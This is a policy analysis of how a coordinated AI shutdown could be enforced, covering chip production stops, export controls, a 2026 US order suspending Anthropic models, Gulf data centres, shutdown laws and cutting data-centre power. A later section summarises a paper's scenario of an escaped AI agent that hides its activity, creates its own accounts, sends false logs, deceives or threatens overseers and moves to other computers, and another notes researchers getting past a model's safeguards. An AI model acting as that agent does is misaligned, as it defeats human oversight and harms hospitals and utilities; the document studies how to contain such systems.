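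A stop limited to AI chips would cost much less. The 3- and 5-nanometre generations, which the main AI accelerators use, brought in 63 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If accelerators still take about 12 per cent of that production, as they did in 2025, they account for about 8 per cent of all wafer revenue. Packaging and the growth of AI since 2025 would raise the figure, perhaps to a fifth of the company's sales. TrendForce reports that these production lines are fully booked, so TSMC could sell some of the freed capacity to other customers. It could not replace all the lost revenue, because AI data centres also buy ordinary server processors and network chips, and those orders would fall too.

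Chips of all kinds made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, and they have become more valuable since. Counterpoint Research found that the market for DRAM, the type of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory, was nearly five times as large in the second quarter of 2026 as a year before. Ordinary DRAM is scarce, in large part because of AI demand. SK Hynix and Samsung could therefore convert some of their AI memory lines to it and still sell the output, but if AI orders ended, prices would fall and the companies would lose far more than their sales of high-bandwidth memory.

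Taiwan has a further reason to hesitate. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for TSMC's chips helps to deter a Chinese invasion, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Analysts disagree about how much it deters Beijing, but a government that believes in it would be slow to show that the world could manage without those chips, and would probably want a security guarantee in return for cooperating.

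### The reported remote shut-off

Disabling the machines in Taiwan's fabs may be a faster way to stop them. *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (Bloomberg Law, May 2024) reports that the two companies could disable the most advanced chipmaking machines after an invasion. It cites anonymous sources familiar with the matter. Two of them said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely. According to the full text, republished by TechCentral, the shut-off applies to EUV machines and comes with the access ASML has for servicing and updating them. The sources also said that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion.

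Nobody confirmed this on the record. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the American departments did not reply. Neither company appears to have confirmed or denied it since. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had come closest to a public statement earlier, when he told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable". His reason, which would hold even without a remote switch, was that a fab depends on a constant supply of foreign materials, spare parts and software.

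The sources described ASML's method but not TSMC's. They did not explain who would give the order, whether engineers in Taiwan could block it by disconnecting the machines, or whether ASML could restart them.

The capability's reported purpose was to deny the fabs to an invader. During an invasion, which is easy to recognise, it would hardly matter if the machines never worked again. In an AI emergency, governments might disagree about whether there was an emergency, TSMC would want its machines working again afterwards, and China would want proof that nobody else was still producing. Taipei might also have no say. If the capability is real, ASML could use it from Veldhoven to stop most advanced chipmaking outside China, perhaps within a day, and no public agreement sets out when it may do so.

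### How Taiwan could be bound

South Korea could ratify a treaty on AI like any other UN member. Taiwan, formally the Republic of China, lost China's UN seat to the People's Republic in 1971. Only about a dozen states recognise it. Beijing claims the island as a province and disputes its right to sign treaties. The UN Secretary-General, who receives ratifications for many large treaties, follows the General Assembly's view of what counts as a state. When Taiwan tried to ratify the two main UN human rights covenants in 2009, the UN refused the documents.

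Taiwan then gave the covenants the force of domestic law on its own, and it invites foreign experts to review its compliance. It could do the same for an AI halt by passing a law that required the economics ministry to stop chip exports whenever a named international body ordered a halt. The other parties would take on the same duty by treaty. Taiwan already follows export-control rules it had no part in writing, since its list of strategic goods is based on the EU's. But its legislature could repeal the halt law at any time, and the other parties would have no legal claim against Taiwan. Taiwanese voters might also object to obeying a body in which Taiwan had no vote.

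Taiwan has a vote in the World Trade Organization (WTO). It joined in January 2002, a few weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The WTO is open to any customs territory with full control over its foreign trade, so Beijing could accept Taiwan as a member without accepting it as a state. An agreement on chip exports could use the same wording and bind Taiwan in its own name. The wording suits an export ban better than a limit on production inside Taiwan, because production is not a customs matter. WTO rules generally forbid export bans, so the parties would have to rely on the exceptions for security or protecting human life.

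Beijing would still have to agree to take part alongside Taiwan, and it has become less willing to do so. Since 2017, it has kept Taiwan out of the World Health Organization's annual assembly, which Taiwan had previously attended as an observer.

The third route is through the United States. It has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan, but the two sign agreements through nominally unofficial offices, including a trade agreement in 2023. After the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the People's Republic in 1971, its inspectors kept visiting Taiwan's reactors under a three-way agreement with the United States. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist exposed a secret weapons programme, the United States pressured Taiwan into shutting down a research reactor. Beijing has tolerated the inspections for half a century, so it might tolerate inspectors in TSMC's fabs on similar terms.

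The United States can also restrict TSMC's production without any action by Taiwan's government. In 2020, it extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. The rule applied to TSMC because its fabs use American equipment, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. A similar American order could probably stop TSMC from making AI chips for anyone. But China would have no say in such an order and no assurance that the United States wouldn't quietly exempt its own companies.

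### How long the existing chips would last

Suppose that every fab in the world stopped making AI chips. If a fixed share *f* of the computing power failed each year, the amount left after *t* years would be:

C(*t*) = C₀ × (1 − *f*)^*t*

C₀ is the computing power at the start. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running by then. The total sold had tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, chipmakers would sell about 33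 million more in 2026, bringing the total to a little over 50 million.

The loss rate is harder to pin down. In 2024, Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faulty GPU memory 72 times. Scaled up to a year, that comes to about 9 failures per 100 GPUs:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

Later publications give a wide range of failure rates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that went 56.6 hours between failures at its best, or about 5 failures per 100 GPUs a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, which would be 24 to 60 per cent a year. But IBM sent much of the failed hardware to the vendor for repair, and none of these figures separates chips that failed permanently from those that returned to service. *Characterizing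 GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects from two and a half years of error records at an American research cluster that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cover failures. This measures how many GPUs are out of action at a given moment, so it does not give a yearly loss either.

Meta's 9 per cent is therefore only a reasonable middle assumption. The table starts from 50 million H100-equivalents and also applies a lower and a higher rate.

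| Years after the stop | Left at 5% yearly loss | Left at 9% | Left at 9%, in millions of H100-equivalents | Left at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 91% | 46 | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 83% | 41 | 64% |
| 3 | 86% | 75% | 38 | 51% |
| 4 | 81% | 69% | 34 | 41% |
| 5 | 77% | 62% | 31 | 33% |
| 6 | 74% | 57% | 28 | 26% |
| 7 | 70% | 52% | 26 | 21% |
| 8 | 66% | 47% | 24 | 17% |
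| 10 | 60% | 39% | 19 | 11% |

If 9 per cent of the computing power is lost each year, half is left after a little over seven years. The total takes nearly ten years to fall to 20 million, its level in late 2025, when companies were already training and selling highly capable models.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, which may make the 20 per cent column look more realistic. However, owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity. If there were no newer chips, they would keep the old ones, repair more of them and perhaps run them more gently. But failures may become more common as chips age, and spare parts would run out if the halt covered those too.

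If AI chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the world would have well over 300 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Stopping production at the end of 2026 would limit the total to about 41 million, roughly an eighth as much. Epoch AI doubts that sales can keep growing this fast, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

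In the first months, the computing power in use would rise. On the same trend, about 40 million H100-equivalents would be running on the day of the order, and about 10 million more would be awaiting installation. If the order only stopped new wafers, TSMC would finish the four months of work already in its fabs, adding about 14 million. The number running could therefore reach about 65 million, and at a loss of 9 per cent a year it would take about five years to fall back to 40 million. An export ban would keep most of the unfinished chips out of use, but not those already delivered.

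Software would keep improving as well. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out that developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of capability. An efficiency gain of 10 per cent a year would cancel out a 9 per cent loss of hardware, and recent gains have been much larger. So their plan for a "Compute Pause Button" on large training runs combines production limits with restrictions built into the chips and a system for tracking the chips. They expect the plan to fail if any of the three is missing.

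A production stop would also freeze the present distribution of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, and Beijing is unlikely to want to make that gap permanent. If China stayed out and Huawei kept producing, the world total would still fall at first. Huawei made 6 per cent of the chips produced in 2025, or less than a million H100-equivalents, while a 9 per cent loss of the existing stock would remove 4.5 million in the first year. But China's stock could hold steady or grow while everyone else's shrank, so the United States would be unlikely to accept a production stop that left out SMIC.

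## The United States and access to models and cloud services

Stopping chip production would leave the installed chips running, so a fast shutdown would need the companies that run models on them to act. Most of the largest of these companies are American. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers within about a day.

### The order to Anthropic

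Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a US government directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check users' nationality, it had shut off both models for Americans too by the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

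The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed it under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a report on the cybersecurity news site HEAL Security. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known time the United States has used export controls on a particular frontier model.

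American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so it could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. It is less clear that using a model over the internet transfers any technology, since the user receives the model's answers but not its weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes this point as open to debate.

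Jeffrey Kessler heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Skipping their review made the order fast, but it also let one department withdraw a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. A company that defied the letter would have risked heavy fines, and its managers up to 20 years in prison. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court.

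The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration. They included an older and much smaller Claude model, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. Kessler said the government had assessed the risk itself, but he described no findings. If Anthropic is right, anyone who wanted this particular help could have got it elsewhere throughout the suspension.

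Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing press reports, puts the number at about 100. The department's letter listed them in an annex and allowed their foreign employees to use the model too. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warning of new weaknesses. S&P Global calls the reversal partial, whereas Anthropic says the government lifted the controls. The accounts may differ because Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for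 its foreign partners on 30 June.

The order was narrower than a shutdown. It did not require Anthropic to delete the weights, stop training or keep its American staff away from the models, and the company presumably kept running Fable 5 internally while it tested the new safeguards. Anthropic's other models and those of every other developer stayed available. But the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal procedure.

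Even so, no other government action has come closer to shutting down a frontier model. It worked quickly because Anthropic controlled all access to the models and chose to comply. Neither condition would hold for a model whose weights are already public. Foreign customers and their governments had no part in the decision and received no warning, so a government that wanted other countries to join a halt would have to explain why the next order would be different.

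### Nayara Energy and the prosecutor's email

Two disputes in 2025 had already shown foreign customers how suddenly an American company could withdraw a service. Neither involved AI.

On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is 49 per cent owned by Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and messaging. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the licences in full and that Microsoft was applying its own reading of European sanctions although no American or Indian law required it to. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July, before the court had ruled. In public, it said only that it was in discussions with the EU about continuity of service.

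The other dispute began in February 2025, when President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, partly because it had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. His administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, first. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never stopped serving it. The two versions are compatible, since Khan could lose his account while the court kept its contract, but it remains unclear who closed the account.

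In both cases, a company decided how far a government's order extended. Microsoft cut off a whole refinery business under a foreign government's sanctions, then reversed the decision within about a week. At the court, only the one person on the list was disconnected. Anthropic went further than its order required because it had no way to do less. Governments planning a joint shutdown would therefore need to tell companies exactly what to stop, or expect each company to interpret the order differently.

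India's foreign ministry responded to the European sanctions by repeating that India does not recognise unilateral sanctions. In September 2025, several Indian ministers publicly switched to software from Zoho, an Indian company, and by October the central government had moved the email accounts of about 1.2 million employees to Zoho. The email contract dates from 2023, so the Nayara affair can't have been the original reason, though it probably strengthened the case for the move. The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Denmark's digital ministry began moving its staff off Microsoft Office in the summer of 2025.

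To reassure European customers, Microsoft promised in April 2025, before the report about Khan's email, to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But an American company generally has to obey a sanctions or export order while contesting it, and Anthropic removed access before arguing its case. Customers could therefore be without service for months even if the company eventually won.

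A frontier model, or the computing power behind it, is harder to replace than email or word processing. A government that gives up American models can turn to Mistral, a French developer, or to openly published models, many of them Chinese. If those are good enough for its purposes, more users will move to systems the United States cannot switch off each time it cuts off access. A joint shutdown would then have to include more developers.

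### American chips in other people's data centres

One American company can stop a model running on Anthropic's own account. Control would be more divided if a Malaysian company owned a data centre with Nvidia chips and rented them to a Chinese developer. The Malaysian company could switch the chips off, and Malaysia's government could order it to. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. The US government would have no physical control over the site, but it claims a continuing say over how the chips are used.

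In November 2026, the United States greatly extended its claim to authority over chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chips in data centres anywhere in the world that rent substantial computing power to companies based in, or with a parent based in, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule was filed for public inspection on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. Previous rules restricted shipping the chips to such companies but left it unclear whether they could rent the same chips in a third country.

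The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750 chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. About 750 chips are far too few to train a frontier model, so the rule would make it hard to train one on rented American hardware. It would do much less to stop a Chinese company from running a model it had already trained, since each copy needs only a few chips and the company could rent chips for different copies at many unconnected sites.

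The most important part of the rule for a shutdown is that it can apply to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre imported its chips for permitted customers and later rents too many to a Chinese company, the new use requires American permission. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips that only run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, are exempt.

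BIS has few inspectors abroad, so it makes the sellers do much of the checking. An exporter must find out whether the data centre knows who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Governments that tolerate evasion could lose their favourable export status or face import restrictions. The rule also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to pass them on. Chips for American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

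None of these measures switches off a chip, so a data centre that ignored the rule could keep serving its Chinese customer. The main American response would be to stop it from getting more chips. This would slowly hurt an operator that wanted to expand, but would barely matter to one that already had all the chips it needed and expected a halt to stop new deliveries anyway. The threat would therefore be much weaker when governments wanted to use it for a shutdown.

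The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS used to tell cloud companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it the missing authority, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, but issued the rule although the bill had not become law. The administration was also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual admission from the agency that has to enforce it.

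The same method could support an agreed halt if the list of forbidden uses were changed. The United States could require permission for any training run above a certain size, whoever the customer was, and the records that data centres must now keep on their customers would help to find violations. Other governments might accept this if they had agreed to the limits. But the current rule serves only to hold back China and other rivals, so Beijing would be unlikely to trust BIS to apply a general rule evenly.

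### Host states in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are buying American chips in large numbers. The American government decides which chips reach each country, and the local government controls the sites that use them. In May 2025, the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

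The US government has allowed AI chip exports to the Gulf in stages. In November 2025, it authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most generous export terms. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule widened access to licence exceptions but did not abolish licensing, contrary to some press accounts that AI hardware would no longer need licences. For AI chips, only approved entities benefit, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), so Washington can still favour one Emirati buyer over another.

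If the US and Emirati governments both wanted to shut down the Abu Dhabi site, either could do it within hours. The US government could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop their work there, or the Emirati authorities could close the buildings.

If Washington ordered a halt and Abu Dhabi refused, the American operators would have to stop, but the chips would still be in G42's buildings, guarded by Emirati police. G42 could try to run other models on them. It would lack American engineers and spare parts, and OpenAI would probably try to lock or erase its own models before leaving. But G42 has technical staff, and the failure rates in the previous section suggest that most of the chips would still work several years later. If Abu Dhabi wanted the site off and Washington didn't, Abu Dhabi could shut it down, and the United States could do little except withhold the next shipment.

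The host state therefore has more leverage in an emergency, while the United States has more over several years, as chips wear out or fall behind newer ones. If a standing agreement bound only the United States, shutting down the large Gulf sites would depend on Emirati and Saudi goodwill. Both governments have spent heavily to make their countries centres of AI and would lose a good deal by closing the sites. They also want future chips and American military protection, which Washington could offer or withhold.

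### Laws for ordering a shutdown

The export letter of June 2026 was an improvised use of a law about foreign access, and such a letter would be poorly suited to an emergency in which the model itself was the danger. Limiting an AI system to American users would not make it safer if it had escaped its operator's control. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act for such emergencies. The bill would require covered developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order them to use it.

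Anthropic was able to cut off all its customers in June because it already had an ordinary way of managing their access. A developer whose agents were running on rented servers in several countries might have no way to stop them all, so the requirement to build a means of shutdown in advance is at least as valuable as the power to order one. An order to an American developer would presumably reach copies that it runs on servers abroad, as long as it still controls them. The order could do little about a foreign developer with no business in the United States, or about weights that other people have downloaded. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the present session ends on 3 January 2027.

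Until there is such a law, the federal government relies on cooperation backed by export controls. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company didn't come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. Yet the November rule formally repealed the only general export control written for model weights, part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced. That leaves individual letters like the one to Anthropic. They are quick and adaptable, but other governments could not predict when Washington would send one, so they are a poor basis for an international promise.

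California came close to a shutdown law earlier than Congress. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law gives no official the power to order a shutdown, though early warning would be useful to whoever has that power.

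The British government rejected a kill-switch power because models could still run elsewhere. That reasoning is sound for a country acting alone, but almost any host country could make the same argument, and if they all did, none would have the legal means to do its part in a joint shutdown. Britain does have a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when there is a threat of serious damage to people, the environment or national security. Ministers could probably use it to close a data centre. The regulations expire after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days at most. No government has used this part of the act, and a company would have grounds to challenge its first use if the evidence of danger was disputed.

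Of the three, the European Union has the most explicit power over models, although that power is limited to its own market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would normally evaluate the model and talk to the developer first, so the process is likely to take weeks or months, whereas the American letter took a day.

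A developer could also comply by leaving the European market and running the model everywhere else. The AI Act mostly does not apply to research before a model's release, so it might not cover a dangerous training run in a European data centre. Stopping the computers there would require powers over the building or its electricity, and those powers belong mainly to the member states.

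## Cutting electricity to data centres

Every data centre needs electricity, so cutting it off is a possible way to shut down AI without developers' cooperation. However, most large data centres have generators that start within seconds of losing grid power, and American law doesn't clearly authorise anyone to disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing.

### The last of six steps

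Colgan and colleagues, a group of political scientists led from Brown University, set out six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. In the table, the deployer is the company that puts a model to use, which may not be the developer.

| Step | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
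| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | It holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the site | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is itself compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges | One connection escapes notice, or the legal powers don't fit |
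| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

Cutting power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise step. Officials would need it only if the developer was unwilling or unable to act, if the system had turned the developer's own tools against the developer, or if people couldn't agree in time that control was lost. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so the failures are likely to occur together. According to Axios, OpenAI says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would speed up the early steps, but only on systems that OpenAI controls.

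In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a data centre that rents space to many companies. The developer has no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new accounts for itself and sends the firm false logs. The hardware is in a known building, but nobody can shut down the software.

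The finding that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough applies to moderately dangerous cases like this one. In an obvious catastrophe, officials might ignore the law. But other governments could hardly rely on that in a standing agreement, because they would have to trust American officials to break their own law on request.

Colgan and colleagues list five ways a power cut could fail, including trouble locating the agent, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the agent is hard because the sites that can run a model are smaller and more numerous than those that can train one. The paper also assumes that the agent can't move to other computers before officials find it and issue an order. If it can, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

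### Backup power

When a data centre loses grid power, batteries take over immediately and diesel generators usually start within seconds. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running. Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, has had at least three such events since 2024.

In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line led dozens of data centres to switch to backup power at once. ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*, a Russian report, puts the number at 60, with a combined demand of 1.5 gigawatts. They did not switch back automatically, so they stayed off the grid for hours. A Wall Street Journal report that alchristie reposted in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* counts about 70 data centres in that event and about 40 in a second one in February 2025. In July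 2026, another fault removed more than 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds, about 3 per cent of all demand on PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of 12 other states.

Operators commonly store enough diesel for one to three days and arrange further deliveries, so a government would also have to stop the fuel trucks. Some generators might fail before their fuel runs out. The power demand of AI training swings so sharply that cranks on small gas engines have broken off, according to Malik in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*. A few AI sites have little backup power. Microsoft said in 2025 that its new Atlanta site would have no generators or battery backup for its GPUs because the local grid was reliable enough. Cutting the site's grid connection would stop those GPUs at once.

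Some companies are building their own power stations. Dozens of temporary gas turbines power SpaceXAI's expansion, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines to get new sites running. A utility can't switch off a site that makes all its own electricity. The pipeline company could shut it down fairly quickly by stopping its gas supply, since most such sites store little gas. But the company might have no way to cut off one customer without entering the site.

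Officials who can enter a data centre don't need the utility to cut its power, because an engineer can shut down the servers or stop the generators by hand. Police with a warrant and a cooperative technician could therefore do more than a grid operator in a control room, provided they know which building to enter.

### Who could order a disconnection

An American utility's contracts generally allow it to disconnect a data centre for unpaid bills or safety reasons. If it cut the power because of a rumour about a dangerous AI system, the customer could sue. A regional grid operator such as PJM can tell utilities to reduce demand, but its job is to keep supply and demand in balance.

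State governments control permits and regulate utilities. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that New York's governor paused state permits in July 2026 for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. Such a pause stops new sites but leaves existing ones running. A governor could also declare an emergency, but emergency powers vary by state and no governor has used them on an AI system.

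The federal Energy Department's main emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets it order companies to generate, deliver and transmit electricity. Congress wrote it to maintain the electricity supply. During a heatwave in July 2026, the department told East Coast data centres to use their generators, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (Kenney, 2026) describes the order as permission. ServerNews adds that PJM warned operators it might ask them to switch, but never did. In October, a further order authorised a power distributor to direct large customers to backup supplies if needed, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). Data centres that follow such orders can continue computing on backup power.

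Section 215A of the same act comes closer. If the president declares a "grid security emergency", the energy secretary can, without a hearing, order measures to protect the grid for 15 days at a time. One ground for declaring an emergency is a malicious electronic attack that threatens the grid. That might cover the agent in the paper's example, which has broken into utilities, but probably not one that only attacked hospitals. No president has declared such an emergency.

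Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it can last up to 14 days. But someone must bring the case and show that serious harm is imminent, which is difficult when the system has falsified the records. An order against the data centre operator would be more useful than one against the utility, because only the operator can turn off the generators.

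The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Even the question of who should decide remains open, according to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026).

### Texas and Georgia

Texas has gone further than most states in regulating large electricity customers. Its Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites that draw 75 megawatts or more. Those connecting after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply during an emergency. Some commentators called this a "kill switch" for data centres.

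Texas law lets ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, cut power to large data centres only when a shortage of electricity would otherwise force it to black out other customers. ERCOT can also direct these sites to start their backup generators instead of reducing their computing. It would therefore have no grounds to cut off a dangerous AI system when electricity was plentiful, and during a shortage the system could keep running on diesel. Texas has nevertheless solved part of the technical problem, because the utility would already have the equipment to cut the power if the legislature added a second ground for doing so.

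A contract could do the same without a new law. OpenAI has signed a 25-year agreement for about 3,200 megawatts at a planned campus in Georgia, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). Georgia Power can reduce deliveries by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. The full reduction would leave 2,200 megawatts, enough for well over a million GPUs at the rate given in the first section. But OpenAI says it will agree with utilities on how much, how quickly and for how long each new campus must reduce its demand. Tom's Hardware reports that automated systems can make such reductions in under a minute. A utility could add a clause requiring the campus to shut down completely, including its generators, if a named authority orders it.

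Utilities and states might be able to insist on such terms while developers are competing for connections, but it would be harder to impose them on sites that already have power. Even rules meant only to relieve the grid meet resistance. In October 2026, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden in shortages, according to Kyrylenko (2026), in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*.

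### Other countries' grids

Colgan and colleagues discuss only American authority. Elsewhere, each host state controls only its own grid, and no international operator can disconnect a data centre. The association of European grid operators coordinates its members but cannot cut power itself.

In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of all metered electricity in 2024. To protect the grid, the energy regulator decided in December 2025 that large new data centres must provide enough generator or battery capacity, on site or nearby, to match the grid power they request. This makes shortages easier to manage, but cutting the grid connection will do less to stop these new sites. Ireland's data centres also serve customers across Europe, so an Irish power cut could disrupt hospitals and companies in countries that had no part in the decision.

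The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles. Two state-owned companies run nearly the whole grid. During a coal shortage in 2021, local authorities across much of the country rationed factories' electricity, often with little notice. Beijing could probably have a data centre disconnected within hours. Foreign governments would find it harder to confirm that the data centre's backup generators were off, especially at a military site.

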